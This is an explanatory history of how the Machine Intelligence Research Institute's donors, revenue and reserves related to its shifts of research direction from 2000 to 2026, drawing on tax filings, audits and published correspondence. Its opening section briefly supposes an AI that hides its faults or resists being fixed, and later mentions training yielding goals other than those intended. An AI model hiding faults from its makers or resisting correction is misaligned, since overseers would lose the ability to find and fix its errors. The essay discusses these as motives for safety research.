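# How MIRI's funding and its research direction changed together, 2000–2026

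## MIRI's changes of direction and three explanations of them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, gives its purpose as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". That purpose has stayed much the same for over a decade, but MIRI has changed how it pursues it several times, and its income and donors changed over the same years.

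Most of MIRI's work has been on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Programmers notice and fix a weak program's mistakes, but a system that plans better than they do might hide its faults or resist being fixed, so they may have to get its goals right beforehand.

Agent foundations, MIRI's main focus from 2013, approaches this through mathematics. Textbook theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside the world it reasons about and has unlimited time to calculate. A real AI is part of the world and smaller than the world it has to model. It must guess at mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and it may build a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Researchers in agent foundations try to define good reasoning and good decisions for such an agent. *Logical Induction* (2016), a well-known paper by Scott Garrabrant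 and four colleagues, gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

### The sequence of directions

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, published a strategy update in which he described MIRI's history as a series of revisions. MIRI was founded to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, then called "Friendly AI". From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built two communities, one focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) and the other on better reasoning in general. It held its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, during that period.

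In 2013, after selling the Summit and changing its name, MIRI made agent foundations its focus. From 2017 to 2020, it prioritized an engineering-heavy set of alignment projects. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. In 2023, it made policy and public communication its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it did so because it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development.

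Bourgon's history simplifies what happened. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's early tax forms gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so it had some concern with an AI's character while it was still aiming for speed. The update also omits a second research agenda, on aligning machine-learning systems, which MIRI announced in July 2016. A year later, MIRI said it would do little work on that agenda because two researchers had left and a third was on leave. It cited neither a new view of AI nor a change in funding, so the causes of a change in direction can be quite ordinary.

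### Who paid

Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the first funding. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became an important funder in the Summit years. According to Timelines, he matched up to $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005–2006 and joined the board of advisors in February 2006. He and his foundation remained significant funders until 2015.

Larger donors followed. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits $15.9 million to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. Of the twelve contributors of at least $500,000 in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, five made their names or fortunes in cryptocurrency, and three of those five are anonymous.

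### Revenue, spending and how to read them

The table shows MIRI's finances in the turning-point years, in millions of dollars, from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets are assets minus debts, and they include money that MIRI is not yet allowed to spend.

| Year | Main direction | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
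| 2012 | Community building | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | Agent foundations begins | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2017 | Engineering programme begins | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | Engineering programme | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2020 | Engineering programme, judged a failure in December | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | Regrouping | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | Regrouping | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2024 | Policy and communication | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

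The latest filing is for 2024, but MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* gives revenue of $4.58 million and spending of $7.66 million.

The jump in MIRI's revenue in 2021 and its apparent collapse in 2022 are largely due to accounting. MIRI uses accrual accounting, under which a gift can count as revenue in one year even if the recipient will spend it over several. In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI announced two gifts that together make up 78 percent of that year's revenue. Buterin gave ether worth $4.4 million. An anonymous investor gave another cryptocurrency, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this second gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025.

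Accountants first record such a gift under net assets with donor restrictions. As each year's share becomes available, they move it to the unrestricted category, which adds nothing to total revenue. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) shows the time-restricted balance falling by exactly $2.5 million that year, from $11.09 million to $8.59 million. The balance fell by the same amount in 2024 and was zero at the end of 2025. So in 2022, when revenue was only $1.91 million, MIRI could also draw on money given in earlier years that had just become available.

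Not every multi-year grant is recorded this way. Open Philanthropy's February 2020 grant was for $7.7 million over two years, but contributions to MIRI in 2020 totaled $7.63 million, so part of the grant must have been recorded in another year.

Tax filings and audits also differ, sometimes widely. For 2022, the filing shows revenue of $1.91 million and the audit shows minus $0.49 million, because the audit includes unrealized investment losses and the tax form does not. Combining the two series would show swings in support that never happened.

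For these reasons, revenue is best treated as a rough record of when donors committed money, and spending as a record of what MIRI did with it. Net assets indicate how long MIRI could operate without raising more money. At the end of 2012, they would have covered about seven months of spending at that year's rate. At the end of 2021, they would have covered more than four years, if the time restriction had allowed it.

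### Three explanations

Three explanations fit at least part of this record. The names below are labels for them and do not stand for rival schools.

On the **views-first account**, MIRI changed direction because its leaders changed their minds about AI, and money played a minor part. The change of about 2003 seems to fit this account. MIRI's leaders gave up a belief about intelligence and morality, and no large gift or lost donor is known from around that date, though the financial record for those years is thin. The end of the engineering programme is better evidence, because MIRI had a financial reason to continue it. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was MIRI's largest up to then, yet ten months later Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep their main efforts on it. Leaders guided by funding would probably have found a reason to continue. Bourgon's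 update states the general principle that MIRI should drop an old strategy and move on if it turns out to be wrong.

According to the **enabling account**, funding determined when MIRI could do its work, how large the work could be and how openly MIRI had to do it, but not its direction. Leaders with seven months' spending in reserve may be convinced that the world needs a new research field but unable to hire researchers for it. Soares (2015) linked that summer's fundraiser, which brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, to growing the research team. MIRI (2025) explained that it aims for two years of reserves because that lets it hire, start long-term projects and decide how much effort to put into fundraising. Without those reserves, it could not tell whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more. After two donors gave another $12.9 million early in 2026, MIRI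 reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it could be much more confident about hiring and ambitious plans.

The enabling account can also be extended to MIRI's direction. Between 2022 and 2024 MIRI took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million, so new revenue covered 28 percent of its costs while it moved from research to policy. It had planned to hold a fundraiser in 2024, its first since 2019. MIRI (2024) explained that it decided against this after finding that it had just over two years of reserves. An organisation that depended on each year's gifts would have had to persuade its funders before or during such a change.

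According to the **donor-pressure account**, donors' preferences, conditions or refusals pushed MIRI towards some work and away from other work. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later led Open Philanthropy, published his reasons for not recommending the institute. Within a year the institute had sold its conference and announced that it would do less outreach and more mathematics. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years. One of its stated reasons was an outside machine-learning researcher's very positive review of *Logical Induction*, so MIRI could see what kind of work had helped win the larger grant.

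Small donors may have exerted pressure too. The 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120, compared with $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's list of possible causes for the drop, which Timelines summarises, includes its policy of keeping results internal by default, which made the research harder for donors to judge. In 2025 MIRI wrote that it did not know how many past funders would support its communications and governance work. With that uncertainty, MIRI may well take donors' likely reactions into account when it plans, even if no donor makes a demand.

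However, this account fits poorly with the events of 2017, when Open Philanthropy rewarded published mathematics and MIRI began the programme whose results it would mostly not publish.

### Telling the explanations apart

A gift that arrives after a decision cannot have caused it, unless the donor had promised it earlier. This test is hard to apply to MIRI because its decisions are hard to date. It began the engineering programme in 2017 and described it in November 2018; it turned to policy in 2023 and announced the turn the following January. The two gifts of May 2021 are a clearer case, because MIRI announced them five months after Soares had written off the engineering programme. They do not explain the programme's end, but they may explain how MIRI could afford two years without a replacement.

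Stated reasons also differ in how much weight they deserve. What people wrote at the time generally deserves more than what they wrote in a later history, and an admission against the writer's interest, such as telling donors that years of work have largely failed, deserves more still. A fair part of the evidence for the enabling account deserves less weight because it comes from fundraising pages, where organizations routinely say that more money would allow more work.

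Spending is harder to misrepresent. Revenue rose from $2.36 million in 2016 to $5.94 million in 2017, and spending then rose to $3.66 million in 2018, $6.05 million in 2019 and $7.72 million in 2020. Revenue more than tripled in 2021, but spending fell for two years running. MIRI had a programme it believed in after the earlier windfall but not after the later one, which suggests that money helped it expand an existing research direction but could not give it a new one.

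This comparison is more informative because the timing of the two windfalls was partly luck. MIRI notes that donors with cryptocurrency wealth have given it substantial support in boom years, and those booms had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of its research. Still, these are only two cases, and the pandemic and a long debate about leaving the Bay Area also disrupted MIRI's plans in 2020 and 2021.

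Formal conditions on donations would be the most direct evidence of pressure from donors, but the accounts contain few that apply to MIRI's own research. MIRI reported that donors had restricted $9.0 million of its $19.7 million in net assets at the end of 2023. Nearly all of that was the time-restricted money, whose donor had limited how fast MIRI could spend it but not what MIRI could spend it on. Donors had restricted $422,270 to particular purposes, almost all of it for AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI hosted.

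Of the $1.2 million in gifts and grants that MIRI recorded in 2023, $921,000 was restricted, and changes in the balances suggest that this money, too, went to AI Impacts. If so, MIRI's own programmes received only about $280,000 in new support in the year it turned to policy. The accounts don't show whether donors held back because they disliked the new direction or because MIRI, with years of reserves, had not asked them. Because accounts don't record refusals, evidence of pressure from donors has to come from what funders wrote, beginning with Karnofsky's essay of May 2012.

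## The move from conferences to mathematics in 2013

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

Karnofsky had doubted the institute for nearly two years before he published his essay. In a June 2010 blog post for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks of AI enormous but did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff and asked them to list everything the institute was doing. The first item he noted was a plan for an expert panel on poorly understood subjects such as diet and nutrition.

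On May 11, 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which raised three objections to the theory of Friendly AI and a longer list of complaints about the institute itself. The institute hoped to give an AI a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) that would be safe for the AI to maximize. Even if it did so, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent, because nobody could have tested the theory before the world's fate depended on it.

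He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, a "tool" AI that would work out which action best achieves a goal and show people the calculation, whereas an "agent" would take the action itself. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car, and a far more capable AI might work the same way. Finally, he doubted that general AI would arrive in one sudden jump. If specialized systems changed the world enough first, he argued, any theory written beforehand would be useless.

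He found few impressive endorsements of the institute, little willingness to test itself against outside standards, and a belief in its own superior rationality that its achievements did not support. Two former employees had stolen $118,803 in 2009, equal to 22 percent of that year's budget. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory. He thought that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than giving, and he advised donors who cared about existential risk to consider a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later grants.

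This was very explicit donor pressure, although Karnofsky did not argue that the institute should have no money at all. His complaint about how staff spent their time was a reason to do more theory, but his three objections implied that the theory would be irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. An institute that wanted only to please him would not necessarily have chosen the mathematics of Friendly AI. It might have tried to build something commercially useful, which he suggested as one way for it to test itself.

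Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, answered in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He conceded much of the criticism of the organization but wrote that he had begun fixing these faults before Karnofsky published. The institute had won judgments against both thieves, and at least three staff members now checked its accounts. He conceded little of the theoretical criticism. He argued that a tool would still need a model of the world and of its user, so building one safely would take the same experts, and that someone would have an economic incentive to turn it into an agent.

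Five months before the sale of the Summit, Muehlhauser gave a financial explanation for the gap between the institute's goals and its activities. He said a Friendly AI team would need "at least a few million dollars a year" and enough capable people willing to join it. Until very recently the institute had had neither, so it had built a movement first. This was the institute's own version of the enabling account.

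The institute's leaders disagreed about how much money mattered. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than it had in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then clarified that he meant only that the institute had had enough money to risk keeping Muehlhauser on the payroll well before anyone knew he would run it.

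### The sale of the Singularity Summit

The sale of the conference began before Karnofsky published his critique. Singularity University, which teaches business and government leaders about new technologies, approached the institute about buying the conference in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The institute was already moving its rationality training into a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality. Timelines dates the announcement of that organization's name to May 8, 2012, three days before Karnofsky's essay appeared. So the institute was giving up one of its two large non-research activities, and had an offer for the other, before he told donors to hold back. He had voiced his doubts earlier, but Singularity University's approach is a simpler explanation for the sale.

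Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on December 6, 2012. It acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org, while the institute would still co-produce the conference in some later years. Because of the deal, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on January 30, 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion between the two organizations. It added that the new name suited its shift towards technical research, but it would have needed a new name in any case.

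Neither side announced the price. They also gave no figures for the Summit's income and costs, so it is unclear whether it had been making or losing money for MIRI. MIRI's total revenue, including donations, stayed below $1.8 million in both 2012 and 2013, which suggests that the sale brought in little compared with the gifts MIRI later received. MIRI does not seem to have been desperate for money when it sold the Summit. According to *SIAI*, a review of its earlier tax filings, it had taken in more than it spent in every year covered except 2008.

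In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called the change a "pivot to research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, not to daily operations. The institute imposed this restriction on itself, and it is the closest thing to a funding condition in this episode.

MIRI opened a fundraiser on the day of the announcement. Its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) told donors that the institute was making a "profound transition" after 12 years of mostly building a movement. Eight supporters put up $115,000 to match other gifts. One of them, Mihály Barasz, worked at Google and had spent a week in November at the institute's first mathematics workshop. So at least one donor already supported the new direction and had no need to press for it from outside.

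The response was only decent. By January 9 the drive had raised $93,000, and the institute had moved the deadline from January 5 to January 20. Even so, Muehlhauser described 2012 as the institute's best fundraising year yet. In July, two months after Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser (2012) had announced $150,000 in matching funds for a summer drive. Some donors may have taken Karnofsky's advice, but if so, others more than made up for them. GiveWell had no support to withdraw, since it had never recommended the institute.

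### The case for mathematics

MIRI chose to commit to mathematical logic after strategic planning from January to March 2013, with input from more than 20 outside advisers. The sale of its conference did not require that choice. MIRI published its reasons on April 13 and did not mention Karnofsky in them (MIRI, 2013).

MIRI was unsure how much more outreach would help, and new efforts at Oxford and Cambridge had prestige that it could not match. Strategic research, on how technology might develop and what anyone could do about it, was valuable but hard to buy, because very few people knew enough to do it well. Mathematics had practical advantages. MIRI thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, and a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a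 draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

These reasons reflect a change in MIRI's view of what a small organization could usefully spend money on, not a new belief about AI. MIRI still thought smarter-than-human AI would be the most important event in history and that the AI's goals had to be right. The views-first account therefore fits 2013 less well than 2003, when Yudkowsky gave up a belief about intelligence itself.

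One problem MIRI had in mind was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the first AI has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if a system of the relevant kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, nor can it prove this about a successor that reasons in the same way. It can do so for a successor with weaker reasoning, but then each generation is weaker than the last.

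The November 2012 workshop had worked on a related difficulty. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. Yudkowsky, Barasz, Paul Christiano and Marcello Herreshoff found a way around part of this by giving sentences probabilities. In their logic, whenever the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does:

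if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly, which avoids the contradiction. The participants judged that the week had produced enough material for one to three papers. This was more than MIRI had expected, since it had held the workshop mainly to learn how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable.

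It was also cheap. MIRI expected most further workshops to cost about $5,000 each. Timelines lists four more in 2013 after the one in April, which would have cost about $20,000 in total at that price, or 3 percent of the year's spending. MIRI described itself as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers, but a bigger reason for waiting, in its view, was that small workshops were a better way to learn how to produce this kind of research.

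The workshops also brought in staff. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended his first in December 2013, and MIRI announced his hiring in March 2014. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, had become a research associate in December 2012. Together they wrote MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, the founding statement of agent foundations. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* announced the agenda to effective altruists and described it as written mainly for a technical audience that included AI scientists.

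### Who paid for the new work

MIRI's spending fell by nearly half in the first year of the new strategy, while its revenue rose slightly. The organizer of the last three Summits left when MIRI sold the event, the media director left in January 2013, and an executive assistant left in April because MIRI's operational needs had changed. Part of the drop in spending came from costs that moved to the Center for Applied Rationality, which now had its own budget. Still, MIRI saved about 59% of the money it received in 2013. It had begun mathematical research on much less than the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had thought a full team would need.

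Larger gifts came afterwards. Around January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment network, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of the network's currency, XRP. The gift equaled 29 percent of MIRI's total 2013 revenue and was an early example of the cryptocurrency donations on which MIRI would later depend heavily.

The older donors did not leave at once. Karnofsky had suspected that Peter Thiel supported the institute for the sake of the Summit, or out of a general interest in ambitious technology, more than for Friendly AI theory. Thiel's support continued until 2015, well after the Summit was sold, which suggests that the Summit was not his only reason. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped match up to $125,000 in donations in the winter of 2010–2011. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn called the Summit valuable and asked for more research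 that would make AI development safer, but the choice of mathematics was MIRI's. Tallinn's own example was a hidden "tripwire" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly, which is closer to engineering than to logic.

In 2015 MIRI received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce risks from powerful technologies. The money came from a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* puts the planned first round at about $6 million. Applicants had to submit research proposals, and MIRI now had an agenda to base one on. The Summit had also helped. Timelines quotes an assessment that it played "a key causal role" in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in the subject and in the creation of the Future of Life Institute. Several of MIRI's larger donors had first heard of it through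 Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Both the Summit's role and the fan fiction's give some support to Muehlhauser's claim that a movement had to come before a research team, though he made it while defending the institute's record.

Soares became executive director in June 2015. In that summer's fundraiser, MIRI told donors that it would open further lines of work if it had more money. This is the clearest case of MIRI tying the range of its research to its income. Its second agenda, on machine learning, was consistent with that offer, but MIRI published it in July 2016, before either of that year's main tests of support.

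The first of these was Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant in August. By then its staff had been discussing strategy with MIRI for years. Karnofsky had taken part in meetings in October 2013 and January 2014, and Muehlhauser had left MIRI for a job at Open Philanthropy in 2015. The argument about mathematics remained unsettled, and Open Philanthropy made the grant despite its reservations about the research. In July 2017 its programme officer Daniel Dewey was still explaining why he found other approaches more promising, such as having AI systems learn from people how to reason. The grant did not require MIRI to abandon agent foundations, although such doubts might have pushed it towards machine learning.

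The other test was the autumn fundraiser, which MIRI (2016) called its "most ambitious funding drive to date". It raised $589,248 against a goal of $750,000. Small donors gave slightly less than in the summer of 2015, when MIRI had offered to expand.

### Whether the money came first

Only the Summit money and the donations of 2012 arrived early enough to have influenced the turn to mathematics. The first workshop took place about three weeks before the sale became public, but the two sides had been in contact for a year, so MIRI may already have been counting on the proceeds. Even without that money, it could have afforded a few $5,000 workshops. If the sale had made the move to mathematics possible, MIRI would presumably have started spending the proceeds on researchers in 2013. Instead, it cut its costs and added to its reserves that year.

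Karnofsky's influence is harder to rule out. His essay came too late to prompt the sale, but MIRI chose mathematics some months after reading it. One of MIRI's reasons was that outside academics would engage with the results, which would address his complaints about endorsements and feedback. Muehlhauser had also promised to improve on both points. But MIRI never cited the essay as a reason for the new strategy, and it chose the subject whose usefulness Karnofsky doubted most. He may have made MIRI more eager for outside approval without changing its mind about what to study.

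MIRI's income explains its hiring of new researchers better than it explains its April 2013 strategy. MIRI announced the hires in March 2014, after a year of saving and about two months after McCaleb's gift.

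## The unpublished research programme of 2017–2020 and the money behind it

### What MIRI was trying to build

MIRI could usefully spend only a limited amount of money on the mathematics it had chosen in 2013, because only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the work. The programme it began in 2017 could also use good engineers, who are much easier to find.

MIRI (2018) described the programme in a post that November. Its most ambitious aim was a new foundation for optimization, the search for solutions that score well on some measure. Modern machine learning mostly relies on gradient descent, in which a program measures a neural network's error, works out which small changes to the network's internal numbers would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats. The resulting network may work very well, but nobody has decided how it works. Soares, whose name was on the post, compared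 this with evolution, which selected for genes that spread and produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Training might likewise produce an AI with goals that differ from the ones its makers were training it to pursue. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower and harder to use.

MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that people could follow step by step inside a machine, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It planned experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into code. Staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language whose strict rules about types of data let programmers reason about a program much as they would about mathematics.

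Soares called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, at ten he had wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and by 20 he had learned the mathematical concepts that resolved the puzzle. By this standard, a program that did nothing useful could still represent progress, and Soares warned that the new methods would not be used to sort pictures of cats any time soon. Outsiders would have found such work hard to judge even if MIRI had published it.

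### Why the results stayed inside MIRI

MIRI announced in the same post that its research would be nondisclosed by default. Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

One reason for not publishing was that a theory of how to build understandable optimizers might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares compared MIRI's possible results to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number instead of a single approximate value. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble.

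This worry was already slowing the research. Staff said they avoided ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas. Soares noted that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret and take money from people other than venture capitalists. The comparison suggests that he wanted some freedom from funders' scrutiny as well as from publicity.

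MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It also expected outside researchers to learn less from it and give it less feedback, and fundraising to become harder because donors would see less of what they were paying for. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It now thought the policy workable, partly because of "funding seeming like less of a bottleneck", although a shortage of money still held MIRI back to some degree.

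That remark is unusually direct evidence for the enabling account, because MIRI itself gave money as a reason it could work less openly. It was also an awkward thing to tell donors shortly before a fundraiser, which makes it more believable.

However, MIRI had started keeping results private before most of the money arrived. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), MIRI said that work on some new and exploratory directions would stay non-public at least through late 2017. It gave the same two main reasons, danger and distraction, and did not mention funding. More money may therefore explain how a temporary rule for some projects became the default for most of MIRI's research, but it does not explain why MIRI first wanted secrecy.

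### Whether a cryptocurrency windfall paid for it

Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, MIRI's income more than doubled, and MIRI started an ambitious new programme. The order of events doesn't quite support the conclusion that the boom paid for the programme.

Benya Fallenstein began the predecessor of this work about three years before the 2018 post, around the end of 2015. In its April 2017 update, MIRI said its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would probably arrive sooner than they had believed. They cited growing investment in AI research and AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players. If less time remained, different research was likely to be useful. MIRI was already recruiting software engineers, though it then wanted them to test ideas related to machine learning.

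MIRI received a surprise gift of $1.01 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor on May 30, 2017, according to its *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). The same investor gave far more in 2021. MIRI announced both the gift and a change in its research priorities in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), but it linked the change to researchers who had joined or left. MIRI had formed its new view of AI and made its first plans for exploratory research before the gift.

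Open Philanthropy paid $1.25 million in October, the first instalment of its three-year grant. In December, 358 donors gave $2,504,625 to MIRI's fundraiser, including $763,970 in ether that Buterin sent near the end. MIRI reported that 66 percent of the fundraiser's total was in cryptocurrency, which comes to about $1.65 million. Adding the May gift brings the cryptocurrency total to $2.66 million. In its review of the year, MIRI (2018) put cryptocurrency at about 42 percent of $5,849,500 in contributions, or $2.46 million. MIRI did not explain the difference. Either total is more than the roughly $2.1 million that MIRI spent in 2017.

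Most of the cryptocurrency arrived in December 2017, so the boom could only affect what MIRI did from 2018 onwards. MIRI's spending in 2017 was at the bottom of the range it had planned in April, before it knew about any of these gifts.

MIRI had said that raising $850,000 in its December fundraiser would put it on track to fully fund its planned expansion, which would roughly double its research staff over 2018 and 2019. Donations in ordinary money came to about that much. This suggests that MIRI could have carried out its plan without that month's cryptocurrency donations, although it already had the May gift in its reserves when the fundraiser began.

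Open Philanthropy became a more important source of MIRI's funding over the following years. The table compares MIRI's spending, from its tax filings, with Open Philanthropy's payments and the amounts raised in the winter fundraisers, in millions of dollars.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Paid by Open Philanthropy | Winter fundraiser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 2.12 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
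| 2019 | 6.05 | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 4.38 | none held |

Open Philanthropy's payments add up to $9.3 million, nearly half of what MIRI spent in the four years. The figure for 2019 leaves out $540,000 that Open Philanthropy added to a grant that November. Cryptocurrency made up about 23 percent of the $5.1 million MIRI raised in 2018, including $1.02 million from a second anonymous Ethereum investor. MIRI's *July 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced another $230,910 in ether from Buterin. Together with the 2017 gifts, these gifts come to about $3.9 million, or a fifth of the four years' spending. Other cryptocurrency gifts in 2019 and 2020 would raise that share somewhat.

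### What the extra money changed

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, and expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. A year later, MIRI (2018) reported that it would spend about $3.5 million in 2018, the amount it had planned for 2019, and forecast $4.8 million for 2019. It ended up spending more than that in both years, just over $3.75 million in 2018 by its own count and about $6 million in 2019.

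MIRI spent much of the extra money on recruiting. In 2018 it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops that introduced programmers to the risks of AI. One participant joined the staff that year and four became interns. MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, offering higher wages to attract engineers, and about $300,000 on securing and renovating a larger office. Some employees had asked for low salaries to keep costs down, and MIRI now gave them raises. It also became more willing to pay competitive salaries to senior engineers such as Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer whom it hired in November 2018.

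Hiring lagged behind spending. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff, with a ninth due to start in February, for a team of 20. It still wanted about ten more by the end of 2021 (MIRI 2019). MIRI had nearly met its hiring goal, but its 2019 spending was about 70 percent higher than it had planned at the end of 2017. So money helped the programme grow, but suitable people were still scarce, even though the new work could use a wider range of them.

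### Whether secrecy cost MIRI money

The 2018 fundraiser opened soon after MIRI announced the nondisclosure policy. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) puts the final total at $951,817, from 348 donors. This was far below the previous year's $2.5 million, but cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and only about 6 percent of the money came from people who held cryptocurrency. The rest came to about $895,000, slightly more than the ordinary donations of December 2017. There is no sign that secrecy reduced giving that winter, although several matching campaigns helped and some donors may not yet have taken in the new policy.

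The next fundraiser had a goal of $1 million and raised $601,120. MIRI acknowledged in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* that several donors had complained about nondisclosure. Some disagreed with the policy, and some felt they could no longer compare MIRI with other places to give. This is a real problem because donors who can't see any results can't tell whether MIRI is making progress in secret or making none.

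MIRI also gave other explanations. Some donors had said they were waiting for the price of ether to recover. A change in US tax law had altered when and how much people gave, fewer matching campaigns were available, and some supporters had left high-paying jobs to work directly on the world's problems. One to four large donors usually had a strong effect on the total, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI did not know how much each factor mattered. The total was about $351,000 lower than in 2018, a drop equal to 6 percent of MIRI's 2019 spending. MIRI could afford that loss even if secrecy caused all of it.

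Open Philanthropy also had to decide how much to give to work it could not easily assess. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, its account of the $3.75 million grant, it said it wanted to cover about half of MIRI's budget. On balance, its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left it skeptical of the research. The outside review of *Logical Induction* had helped persuade it to give more, but that review was at best indirect evidence about the new programme.

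From 2019 a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the size of the grants. Members read material that the organizations had submitted, discussed how much more money each could use, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It introduced this method because it struggled to understand its large grantees in the effective altruism community well enough to oversee them. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy admitted that its vetting fell short of what it wanted, and that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated more deeply than it had.

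The admission covered several organizations and did not mention MIRI's secrecy. But it matters more for MIRI than for a group that publishes its work, because small donors who could not judge the research may have taken Open Philanthropy's growing support as a sign that somebody had checked it thoroughly.

The committee's first grant to MIRI was for $2,112,500 over two years, as MIRI (2019) announced in April. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the total as $2,652,500 because it includes the $540,000 added in November.

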